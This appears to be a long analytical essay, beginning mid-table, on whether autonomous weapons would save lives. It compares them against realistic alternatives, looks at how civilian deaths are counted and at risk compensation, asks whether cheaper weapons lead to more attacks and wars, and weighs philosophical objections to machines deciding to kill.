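| Remotely piloted drones | 5 | 1 more death |
| Well-trained crews with time | 4 | 2 more deaths |
| Soldiers aided by software | 3 | 3 more deaths |
| No attack | 0 | 6 more deaths |

The drones perform equally well in every row. A manufacturer who says they save 34 lives and a campaigner who says they cause 6 more deaths could both be right about the same 100 attacks, because they are comparing the drones with different alternatives.

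The zero in the last row covers only deaths from the attacks. If the 100 launchers would otherwise have killed 10 civilians, using the drones to destroy the launchers would save 4 civilians overall.

Anyone judging a human-control mandate should base the comparison on what the army would actually do under it, which is probably a mixture. Suppose the army would use piloted drones for 70 of the 100 attacks, fall back on artillery for 10 where jamming cuts the pilots off, and cancel the other 20. If the launchers spared by the cancellations do no harm, 7.5 civilians would die (70 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40), 1.5 more than without the mandate. If the army instead canceled five of those artillery attacks, 5.5 civilians would die, 0.5 fewer than without the mandate. Those five cancellations would reverse the result even though the drones and pilots performed just as well in both cases.

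### What defenders compare the weapons with

Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reports an April 2025 TED talk in which Palmer Luckey of Anduril defended AI that would let a mine distinguish a school bus from Russian armor. Luckey is right about mines, since an ordinary mine can't detect what kind of vehicle is driving over it and almost any recognition software would be an improvement. But that doesn't show that the software would identify vehicles better than a soldier with binoculars.

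He did consider remote control as an alternative. He argued that modern wars involve too many machines for each to have its own operator, and that an enemy who learns to jam the control links can defeat every machine that depends on them. If he is right, a remotely piloted drone won't always be available, and in some places the realistic baseline is artillery.

Luckey's later example, in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), was telling a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat. He said he would bet his life on the software, because a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are unmistakable. He also told the audience not to trust him, since he makes billions of dollars from weapons. He is probably right about the destroyer, but a trained sailor with the same sensor data could presumably recognize it too, so the software's main advantage would be speed, and it might not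 save any fishermen.

Horowitz told Schneider that weapons with autonomous functions are far better than what came before, "the area bombing of World War II". Schneider thought that attacking a recently bombed Hezbollah compound that way would have killed tens of thousands of people instead of 50 or 100. But requiring human control wouldn't bring back area bombing. Much of the improvement since then comes from guidance, which helps a weapon hit its target but doesn't ensure that the target was well chosen. Horowitz pointed out that a radar-homing missile will hit a radar on the roof of a school.

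The US government made a broader case in the paper it submitted to the UN talks in Geneva. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) begins with driverless cars, which could save lives by reducing accidents, and says that similar technology might save lives in war. It lists five benefits:

- weapons that disarm or destroy themselves if they miss or are no longer needed
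- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians
- better predictions of what an attack will damage
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
- robots and defensive systems that give soldiers time to think before they shoot back

Several of the paper's examples compare precise weapons with cruder ones. In Vietnam, hundreds of American sorties over seven years failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded. A small missile then in development was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a meter of its target, so that forces could avoid using a larger weapon. Both examples show real advantages of precision, but a person can choose the target of a laser-guided bomb or a small missile. Requiring people to approve every attack would preserve most of the five benefits and would conflict mainly with automatic target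 selection and engagement, and with some defenses against incoming rockets. The paper therefore makes a good case for military software but a much weaker one against human control.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin compares robots with soldiers who shoot out of fear or revenge. A robot feels neither fear nor anger, and because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can hold fire until it is sure. The comparison is fair for an average soldier under fire. But a drone pilot far from the battlefield isn't in danger either, so an army could get part of this benefit by moving the soldier out of danger and leaving the decision with a person. A lack of anger also doesn't guarantee restraint. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the history of systematic killing, argues that such killing has degraded both its victims and the people who carried it out.

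In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Mark Gubrud, a physicist who wants a ban, accepts that an autonomous weapon could do less harm than a cruder one "if those were the only choices". But he says that robotic weapons under human control could often be just as effective, or that it might be possible to avoid violence altogether. He gives no figures and thinks people could argue endlessly about which situation is more common.

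Remote control isn't always as careful as Gubrud's reply assumes. Larry Lewis's report for CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, cites a study which found that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. The drones had good cameras and precise missiles, but Lewis found that their complicated chains of command kept information from the people who needed it. He also thinks the drones' reputation for precision made forces careless in choosing targets. The result applies to one period of one war, but it shows that the piloted-drone row of the table needs real data as much as the autonomous row does.

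### Why people kill civilians by mistake

Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan to misidentification. Troops aimed at civilians by mistake about as often as they harmed civilians who were near a legitimate target, though many people assume that the latter is the main cause of civilian deaths.

Better sensors could have prevented some of these mistakes. On May 15, 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw a group of people digging on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their scarves. A machine that could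 reliably tell a sickle from a rifle at that distance might have prevented the attack.

In other cases people saw accurately but misunderstood what they saw. After a drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed, according to *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025). But *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) explains that the people watching had also taken ordinary actions as signs of a bomb plot. These included loading a package gently into a car and stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, which sharper video would still have shown.

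Hathaway and Khan found a similar mistake in Syria in November 2016. A US task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa and decided that white bags in a walled compound held ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck leaving the compound, mistook reflections of the blast off a nearby building for secondary explosions, and treated these as confirmation. It then struck three buildings. Military reviewers later concluded that the site was more likely a cotton gin.

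Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader whose men shot two of their own, writes that every input he had "pointed in the same direction". He doesn't blame exhaustion or panic, although he was twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. A machine relying on the same reports would have had the same reason to fire, unless it could independently locate the other Rangers.

Sometimes the person who decides to attack lacks information that others have. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone's crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the occupants could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometers from the American troops they were supposedly going to attack. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that the group included children, but the soldiers on the ground who made the decision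 never heard this. Helicopters attacked and caused 23 civilian casualties.

Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, describes a similar breakdown in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. Better recognition software could have helped, but so could better communication between the two controllers.

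Cummings' other case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps had produced the wrong coordinates and the reviewers missed the error, so a satellite-guided bomb flew accurately to the wrong building. Cummings argues that self-guiding missiles such as the Tomahawk are already more accurate than pilots against fixed targets like this, and that they go wrong only when people pick the wrong target or enter the wrong data.

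On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawks hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. If they are right, an independent check on what the building was might have saved lives, but a more accurate missile would not have.

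### What better software could fix

Hathaway and Khan provide the best evidence on how common each kind of error is. They analyzed more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, which Khan, a journalist, had sued the Pentagon to obtain. In its own records, the military attributed 4% of the cases it accepted to misidentification. Misidentification was a major factor at 17% of the sites *New York Times* reporters visited.

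More often, attackers failed to notice civilians at all. This was a factor in about a fifth of the cases in the Pentagon's documents and in 37% of the accepted cases the reporters visited. That 37% accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites of those accepted cases.

When attackers fail to notice civilians, the reason is often that nobody looked for long, rather than that the sensors were poor. In March 2017, US forces struck four buildings in Tabqa, Syria, and at first every strike seemed to have gone as planned. A later review found that the case against one supposed headquarters rested on a single report almost six months old, and that the military had only about a minute of video of the site. The intelligence files on a supposed weapons factory were 10 and 28 months old and showed that it had been a bakery. The review concluded that the strikes had killed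 ten civilians. An autonomous weapon sent to attack the same buildings would have killed them too, unless it could recognize the civilians on arrival and call off the attack.

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) gives a more hopeful view of what software could do. CNA researchers studied more than 2,000 incidents, sorted the causes into 12 "pathways to harm", and concluded that AI could help with all of them. Software could warn an operator that someone has walked into the target area, or that extra cars have appeared outside a building since planners estimated the likely casualties. It could also detect when a drone has started following the wrong vehicle, or recognize a red cross on a roof, which soldiers are more likely to miss now that many of their sensors work in infrared.

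In all of these examples, the software informs a person, who still decides. The benefits therefore belong in the "soldiers aided by software" row of the table, and a defender of autonomous weapons has to show that removing the soldier would reduce deaths further. That could be true if operators ignore good warnings or trust bad ones, but nobody has published a comparison of aided soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same engagements.

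Armies can also reduce mistakes without new machines. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan spent more time learning what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation, and planned so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. It caused fewer civilian casualties over time. Lewis found no apparent harm to its missions and no increase in its own casualties.

The baseline can also get worse. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says that the Pentagon hired about 166 people under President Biden to work on reducing civilian harm, and that Hegseth's Pentagon eliminated their positions. If soldiers now make more mistakes, an autonomous weapon could look safer without having improved. Part of that advantage would disappear if the Pentagon rehired the staff.

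Cummings proposes that any autonomous weapon used against moving or unexpected targets should have to be proven significantly better than humans "in similar circumstances". Lewis wants governments to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons, and suggests that if the autonomous ones do better, the law of war might require their use as a feasible precaution. Both tests are sensible, but "similar circumstances" should include similar time, intelligence and software. Otherwise the weapon could look better because of advantages that a soldier could also have had.

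### Counting the dead

Even with the right baseline, the two death tolls have to be measured the same way. When someone reported civilian deaths in Iraq or Syria, US officials compared the report with their record of strikes and reviewed video, chat logs and the original intelligence. They called a report "credible" if they thought it more likely than not that a strike had hurt civilians. Of the reports Hathaway and Khan studied, officials accepted just over 200 and rejected about 1,100.

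The *Times* reporters visited the strike sites instead. At 35 sites where they could find the exact point of impact and people who had been there, they photographed wreckage, interviewed survivors, and checked death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. They often found that civilians had died in cases the military had rejected as "noncredible". The military acknowledged killing or injuring children in 27% of the cases it accepted, while the reporters found that children had been killed or injured in 62% of the cases in their sample on the ground. A later review of one strike in Ramadi found that an "unknown heavy object" someone had dragged into a building was a small person, probably a child.

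Local investigations have weaknesses too. Reporters can't reach every site, and witnesses may be afraid to say that fighters were present. Counts can differ even for a widely known strike. Published death tolls for the Minab school range from 150 to 175, and members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An imperfect method may be good enough for comparing weapons if investigators apply it equally to both. But comparing an official count for machines with an independent count for soldiers would make the machines look much safer than they are.

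It can also be hard to decide who was a civilian. In Mosul in 2015, a strike on two homes killed four civilians. The attackers had seen up to seven men outside and no weapons, but they thought this meant little because Islamic State fighters often hid their weapons. The 1977 Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. An army that presumes the opposite will record fewer civilian deaths from the same attack.

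This is a particular danger with autonomous weapons, because the software's own label might end up in the official record. Suppose a drone classifies eight men in a truck as fighters and kills them, but five were farmers. If nobody visits the site and the army copies the drone's label into its records, the drone's apparent error rate will be zero however badly it performed.

A count of mistakes also leaves out civilian deaths that the attacker foresaw and the law allowed. Suppose that in 100 attacks, soldiers kill 4 civilians by mistake and 10 as foreseen, lawful losses, while a drone with a larger warhead kills 2 by mistake and 14 as foreseen, lawful losses. The drone kills half as many civilians by mistake but two more in total. Claims about lives saved should therefore use total civilian deaths, leaving the count of mistakes for claims about accuracy.

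Road death statistics count everyone, including a drunk driver killed in a crash he caused. Claims about weapons usually leave out enemy fighters, since killing them is often the purpose of the attack, and sometimes leave out the attacker's own troops. Friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a weapon that reduced it would save lives that a civilian count would miss.

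Counting enemy deaths can reverse a comparison between weapons. Suppose two weapons can each disable the same radar station. One kills 3 civilians and 20 enemy soldiers, and the other kills 4 civilians and 5 soldiers. The first is better if only civilian deaths count, but the second is better if all deaths count equally, because it kills 9 people instead of 23. The law of war allows armies to kill enemy soldiers who are still fighting, so leaving out their deaths is defensible if the person making the claim discloses it. But a count limited to civilians would also leave out soldiers the law protects, such as those who had surrendered or were badly wounded.

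## Could fewer errors per attack still mean more deaths?

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks a year and kills an average of 0.10 civilians in each, or 100 in total. It then switches to an autonomous weapon that kills an average of 0.05 per attack. If the army still attacks 1,000 times a year, 50 civilians will die. But if the weapon is so cheap and convenient that the army attacks 3,000 times, 150 will die, even though each attack kills half as many civilians on average.

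The argument from cars to weapons multiplies both harm rates by the same exposure. If exposure can change, each harm rate needs its own:

change in deaths = (attacks with the machine × machine harm rate) − (attacks without it × human harm rate)

In this example, deaths break even at 2,000 attacks (100 / 0.05). A much safer weapon leaves far more room for extra attacks than a slightly safer one:

| Reduction in civilian deaths per attack | Break-even point, starting from 1,000 attacks |
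|---|---|
| 20% | 1,250 attacks |
| 50% | 2,000 attacks |
| 80% | 5,000 attacks |
| 95% | 20,000 attacks |

An army might pass the break-even point by attacking more often in a war it is already fighting, or governments might start more wars and let them go on longer. People who feel protected might also take more risks, which would raise the harm rate. If commanders trusted the new weapon enough to use it in crowded streets where they would once have held back, it might kill 0.08 civilians per attack instead of 0.05, and the break-even point would fall to 1,250 attacks.

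### Safer cars and riskier drivers

Economists have argued for 50 years about whether people drive more dangerously in safer cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence that drivers had responded by taking more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) explains that, in Peltzman's account, more deaths among people outside the cars canceled out the benefit to the people inside.

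Later studies disagreed about the size of the effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting behavior, but that these tests used aggregate data such as national totals. Researchers can't tell from such totals whether the people in the safer cars took the extra risks. Overall, the evidence suggests that drivers give up some of the added safety, but usually not all of it.

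Racing drivers may cancel out the whole safety gain by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash easier to survive. Racing drivers are a poor guide to commuters because their job is to use any extra safety to go faster, but they may be a better guide to commanders, who are also trying to beat an opponent.

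In Peltzman's account, the device protects the driver and the extra risk falls on pedestrians. The closest military parallel comes from Larry Lewis of CNA, who found that drones' reputation for precision made American forces careless in choosing targets. The crews were safe and the weapons were accurate, but the carelessness harmed civilians. This is one analyst's reading of one war, and nobody has measured how much of the drones' advantage the carelessness offset.

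### Extra miles

A driverless car has no driver who could become careless, but pedestrians might step in front of it more readily if they trust it to stop. The larger concern is that people will travel more or send their cars out empty.

Harb, Malik and colleagues, in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, tested this by giving 43 households in the Sacramento area a personal chauffeur for one or two weeks, to imitate owning a self-driving car. The households made 25% more trips, and the chauffeur was alone in the car for 85% of the additional trips. Total distance driven rose 60%, and empty trips accounted for over half the increase.

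With 60% more driving, the harm rate per mile would have to fall by 37.5% to keep total harm the same (1 / 1.6 = 0.625). Cars that were 10% safer per mile than human drivers would cause 44% more harm overall. Cars as safe as Waymo's, with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, would still reduce total injury crashes by about 71%.

The 60% figure may be too high for ordinary life, since a family that has a chauffeur for only a week may save up errands for that week. It is also much higher than the 14% that Sparrow and Howard cited. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) reports that some studies find driverless cars ease congestion, while others find they increase travel. But people have only so many places to go, and even the 60% figure is far below the fivefold increase that would cancel Waymo's advantage.

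### More attacks within a war

The number of attacks can grow much faster than the number of car trips. American drone strikes rose from around 50 under President George W. Bush to more than 500 under President Obama, according to Political Violence at Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?*. If all the additional strikes had happened only because drones were available, each strike would have had to do 90% less harm to keep the total the same.

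Some of those strikes must have replaced attacks by crewed aircraft, though, and the two presidents differed in other ways. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) used language analysis to measure how willing each president was to take risks during the war in Afghanistan. Political Violence at a Glance attributes Obama's heavy use of drones to his dislike of risk and says Bush was more willing to send crewed planes. The strike counts alone can't show how many attacks would not have happened without drones.

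Making those drones autonomous would have reduced the need for pilots but not made them any safer, because they were already far from danger. If an army has 100 drone crews and each can carry out 10 attacks a month, it can't exceed 1,000 attacks a month, however many drones it buys. If the drones choose their own targets, the number of attacks is limited only by the supply of drones and targets. Software that only suggests targets, like Israel's, can remove a similar bottleneck even if a person approves every strike.

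Drones are already plentiful in some wars. In early 2025, Ukraine said it would make up to 4 million that year (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025, *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*). When there are so many drones, a shortage of trained pilots and working radio links may be what limits the number of attacks. Requiring a person to approve each attack would keep part of that limit in place, so it could reduce civilian deaths even if the person never made a better decision than the machine.

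### Would governments use force more readily?

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because governments see them as less risky. The campaign group Drone Wars UK reports in *Drones do 'lower threshold for use of lethal force' academic study finds* that Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, has said much the same.

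The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with an experiment, reported in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019). He asked 78 military officers to imagine a mission to destroy a rival country's chemical weapons facility. He told some that the United States would use ground troops, others that it would use a crewed bomber, and the rest that it would use remotely piloted drones. He told all of them that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate chance of success. He also put the scenario to 303 members of the public.

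| Force in the scenario | Officers who would launch the mission | Members of the public who would launch it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 63% | 57% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% | 52% |
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% |

If the officers' answers translated directly into attacks, replacing crewed bombers with drones would roughly double the number of attacks. To keep total harm from rising, each drone attack would have to be about 51% less harmful than a bomber attack. If drones replaced ground troops, the required reduction would be about 87%. But each group had only about 26 officers, and the margin of error for the share willing to launch drones runs from 43% to 80%. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces, yet 37% still refused to launch. Those who refused worried, among other things, that a failed strike might provoke the enemy into using the chemical weapons.

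The type of force made no significant difference to the public. Lin-Greenberg thought this might be because civilians are never asked to launch a mission, so in a second survey he asked 1,609 adults whether they approved of the government's plan. This time drones were the most popular option, whether he described the mission as likely or unlikely to succeed.

In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) doubt that drones themselves cause such differences. Leaders may choose drones when a mission would be especially dangerous for troops, so people can infer the danger from the choice of weapon. In three experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States used drones or ground troops, and support for the two was then the same. This weakens the evidence about voters more than the evidence about the officers,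 who all read the same odds of an enemy attack.

These experiments all compare human-piloted drones with crewed aircraft or ground troops, so they don't show that autonomy would lower the threshold any further. In the forum post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, argues that remote control protects soldiers just as well as autonomy does, so governments that had to give up autonomous weapons would have much the same incentive to fight. If he is right, requiring human control is the wrong way to keep governments reluctant to start wars, except where jamming or a shortage of pilots makes remote control an unrealistic substitute.

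### Clashes that stay small

If governments use force more often, the total harm still depends on how many clashes grow into wars. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recreated this contrast in seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that had lost a crewed plane and its four crew members did. Seven games are too few for statistical tests, but a separate survey of officers supported the result.

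Suppose 10 clashes between crewed forces each have a 10% chance of becoming a war, for an average of 1 war. If drones triple the number of clashes but cut the chance per clash to 2%, the average falls to 0.6. If they cut it only to 4%, the average rises to 1.2. As with attacks, the total falls only if the risk per clash drops by a larger factor than the number of clashes grows. Nobody knows the real figures.

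The games also covered only how the side that lost the aircraft reacted. A country whose people die in a drone strike has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb. Lin-Greenberg himself warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who see drones as low-risk get into more confrontations. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he lists greater autonomy among the unanswered questions.

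Cook (2026), in *The moral hazard of bloodless air battles*, worries that uncrewed long-range weapons make conflicts easier to enter, and sees this hazard in the short conflicts of 2025, which countries fought mainly with such weapons. In May, India and Pakistan exchanged strikes without sending crewed aircraft across the border. The United States attacked the Houthis in Yemen for 52 days that spring. But the brevity of these conflicts could also mean that remote fighting is easier to contain, and we can't tell from these examples which conflicts governments would have avoided if they had had to risk more of their own people.

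### Longer civil wars

Schwartz and his coauthors think drones make civil wars more likely, longer and deadlier. Commercial drones cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so weak rebel groups can now afford some airpower. By 2023, 91 non-state groups had launched drone attacks, up from six in 2018. Drones also let foreign governments intervene without risking their own troops. In Sudan, Iran supplied drones to the army while the United Arab Emirates supplied them to its opponents. Constant drone surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, so neither side can advance quickly.

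Schwartz and colleagues argue from individual cases, so they can't separate the effect of drones from the other reasons these wars have lasted. Drones have also helped the weaker side survive in both Ukraine and Sudan. A country that holds off an invader with drones will fight a longer war than one that surrenders in a week. Even if more people die in the longer war, the country was not necessarily wrong to use drones.

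### Does the objection apply to every weapon?

Bradley Strawser, defending remotely piloted drones in 2010, replied that the worry about easier wars "strikes at any asymmetry in military-technological development whatsoever". Dombrovszki extends Strawser's reply to autonomous weapons. Cannons, steamships and nuclear weapons also gave some countries a sudden advantage that could have tempted them into unjust wars. Dombrovszki argues that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason should oppose every new military technology except medical ones.

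This is a good answer to someone who thinks autonomous weapons are uniquely tempting, but it doesn't support the claim that they will save lives on balance. If cannons also led to more wars, that is a reason to expect autonomous weapons to do the same, and to include the deaths from those wars in the estimate. Critics can judge each military technology separately, by how much easier it makes fighting and how much harm it prevents. Body armor saves soldiers, but they still have to go to the battlefield. A weapon that replaces them could have a much larger effect on a government's decision to go to war.

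Bogosian thinks that opposing the weapons because they protect soldiers amounts to letting soldiers die in order to influence politicians. He accepts that the consequences matter, though. Assuming that half of those who die in wars are civilians, he calculates that robots would increase total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks robots could raise or lower total casualties, with better results in wars of national security than in foreign interventions.

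His total includes soldiers, so civilian deaths could rise without increasing it. If half of the dead are civilians and machines replaced every soldier on both sides, deaths per war would fall by half. The number of wars could then double before total deaths increased, but twice as many civilians would die.

### Attacks that prevent other attacks

Some of the extra attacks could save lives, for example by destroying rocket launchers that would have killed civilians. The broadest evidence for this comes from *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism or Are They Counterproductive?*, which studied how terrorism changed in 18 countries that obtained armed drones. The MIT Center for International Studies reports that terrorist attacks fell by 35% and deaths from them by 75% a year, though the figures vary with the statistical model used. They don't include people killed by the drones. Governments that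 buy armed drones may also be improving their police and intelligence services, which could explain part of the decline.

*The drawbacks of drones*, by contrast, found that American strikes in Pakistan that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Strikes that killed civilians had no detectable effect on terrorism. An accurate strike on a lawful target could therefore still raise the civilian death toll, and a count of the drone's own mistakes would not include those deaths.

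Better weapons might also end a war sooner. Schwartz and colleagues accept that drones can bring a quick victory against an army with poor air defenses, and give Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh as an example. Better weapons might even prevent a war. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that drones make a country's threats more believable because they help it sustain a long war. The threat doesn't have to be carried out if the enemy believes it and backs down, but otherwise the country's ability to keep fighting makes the war longer.

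The case is strongest for weapons that only shoot down incoming missiles. A ship's Phalanx gun fires only after an enemy has launched a missile, so the enemy largely determines how often it is used. The gun gives its owner no new way to attack, though a government that feels safe behind good defenses might still provoke its neighbors more, much as Peltzman thought drivers took more risks in safer cars.

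## Does it matter that weapons kill on purpose?

When a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian, something has gone wrong and the company will try to stop it from happening again, whereas an autonomous weapon that kills an enemy soldier has usually done what its makers wanted. The formula for lives lost to a human-control mandate covers only deaths that people are trying to avoid, so it leaves out any moral objection to attacks that go as planned.

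### Accidents, civilian casualties and targets

The comparison involves road deaths, civilian deaths in attacks and the deaths of combatants. The people responsible for them intend different things:

| Who dies | What the people responsible intended |
|---|---|
| Someone in a road crash | To make a trip without hurting anybody |
| A civilian near a target | To hit something else, whether or not they foresaw the death |
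| A civilian mistaken for a fighter | To kill this person, in the false belief that they were a fighter |
| A combatant | Usually to kill this person |

The car analogy compares road deaths to civilian deaths in war, since a better machine could reduce both. The comparison works well for civilians the attacker never noticed, but less well for cases of mistaken identity. The American soldiers who killed a girl cutting grass in Kunar province aimed at her group on purpose but were mistaken about who she was. The death of a combatant has no counterpart on the road, because self-driving cars are not meant to kill anyone.

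Philosophers often use a story about two bomber pilots to explain the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it. One pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill 100 people who live next door. The other bombs the homes of 100 people, hoping that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Both want to end the war, and both expect 100 civilians to die. If everyone happens to be away that day, the pilot who bombed the factory has still succeeded and is relieved that nobody died, but the other has failed because his plan depended on their deaths.

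Most people judge the pilot who bombed the homes more harshly, and so does the law of war. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences may see no difference, since the same number of people were expected to die.

A company that runs a large enough fleet of driverless cars can foresee that one of them will eventually kill somebody, but it loses nothing if nobody ever dies. Similarly, an army that sends a Harpy to destroy a radar still achieves its aim if the radar's crew is away. But sending a drone to hunt soldiers in a trench is pointless if the trench is empty. The objection to killing on purpose is therefore much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target radars or missiles. The ICRC has made a similar distinction since 2021, asking governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict most others.

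### A soldier who doesn't care

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would apply to autonomous weapons even if they made no more mistakes than soldiers. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who makes a life-and-death decision in war must act for the right reasons. It isn't enough that the target is lawful and the result is good.
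2. This applies to each decision to kill on the battlefield, as well as to the leaders' decision to go to war.
3. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, but a machine can't act for reasons.
4. So there is something seriously wrong with letting a machine make these decisions, even if it picks the same targets as a good soldier.

The first premise builds on an old idea in just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when war is justified and how people may fight it. The idea is that a country can have a just cause but a bad intention, as when it rescues its neighbor from invasion only because it wants the neighbor's oil. The third premise relies on a view of what it takes to act for a reason. A soldier who holds fire because a child is in the doorway treats the child as a reason not to shoot. Software might hold fire in the same situation, but on this view it has nothing like a belief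 that the child matters.

Purves and his coauthors imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he is "completely unmoved by the harm he causes". He likes following orders, obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality, and kills many enemy soldiers. Anyone troubled by sending him to war, they argue, should be equally troubled by sending a machine. They know that some sociopaths get into real armies, but think a government that chose to fight its wars with large numbers of them would be doing something much worse.

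Better test results wouldn't answer this objection. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a paper that disputes the objection, explains that it is supposed to hold even if machines make moral decisions as well as people do.

But the sociopath may instead bother us because, in real life, we would expect a man who doesn't care about suffering to do something terrible as soon as nobody was watching. In the story, he always obeys the rules, but it is hard to imagine him without suspecting that he would break them. If that suspicion is the source of our discomfort, the example shows only that we want soldiers to be reliable, and a reliable machine would satisfy us.

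*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares the machine with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Soldiers usually act for decent reasons, but some kill out of hatred or revenge. A machine can't, so the paper argues that it is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons. Real soldiers are a fair baseline, but the comparison doesn't settle the matter. If 90 soldiers out of 100 act for good reasons and 10 act out of hatred, replacing them all with machines removes the 90 good motives along with the 10 bad ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse hatred is than indifference.

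### Would the argument rule out cars too?

A driverless car can't act for reasons either, and it might one day have to choose between hitting one person and hitting another. Purves and his coauthors argued for treating it differently because engineers build cars for a peaceful purpose, and because a car rarely faces lethal choices, while a weapon has to make them continually.

They didn't insist on the distinction. In a passage that Dombrovszki quotes, they say they are "not ultimately concerned about our argument ruling out driverless cars", because any AI that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard. But a car that hits a pedestrian because it failed to detect her hasn't made a decision about her life, so the argument would probably apply to driverless cars only in the rare emergencies when the software chooses whom to hit.

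Dombrovszki finds neither reason persuasive. He responds to the point about frequency by arguing that combatants are lawful targets, so only accidental killings of noncombatants should count. By that measure, he says, weapons still do worse than cars, but not by much. He adds that Purves and his coauthors never say how many lethal decisions would be too many.

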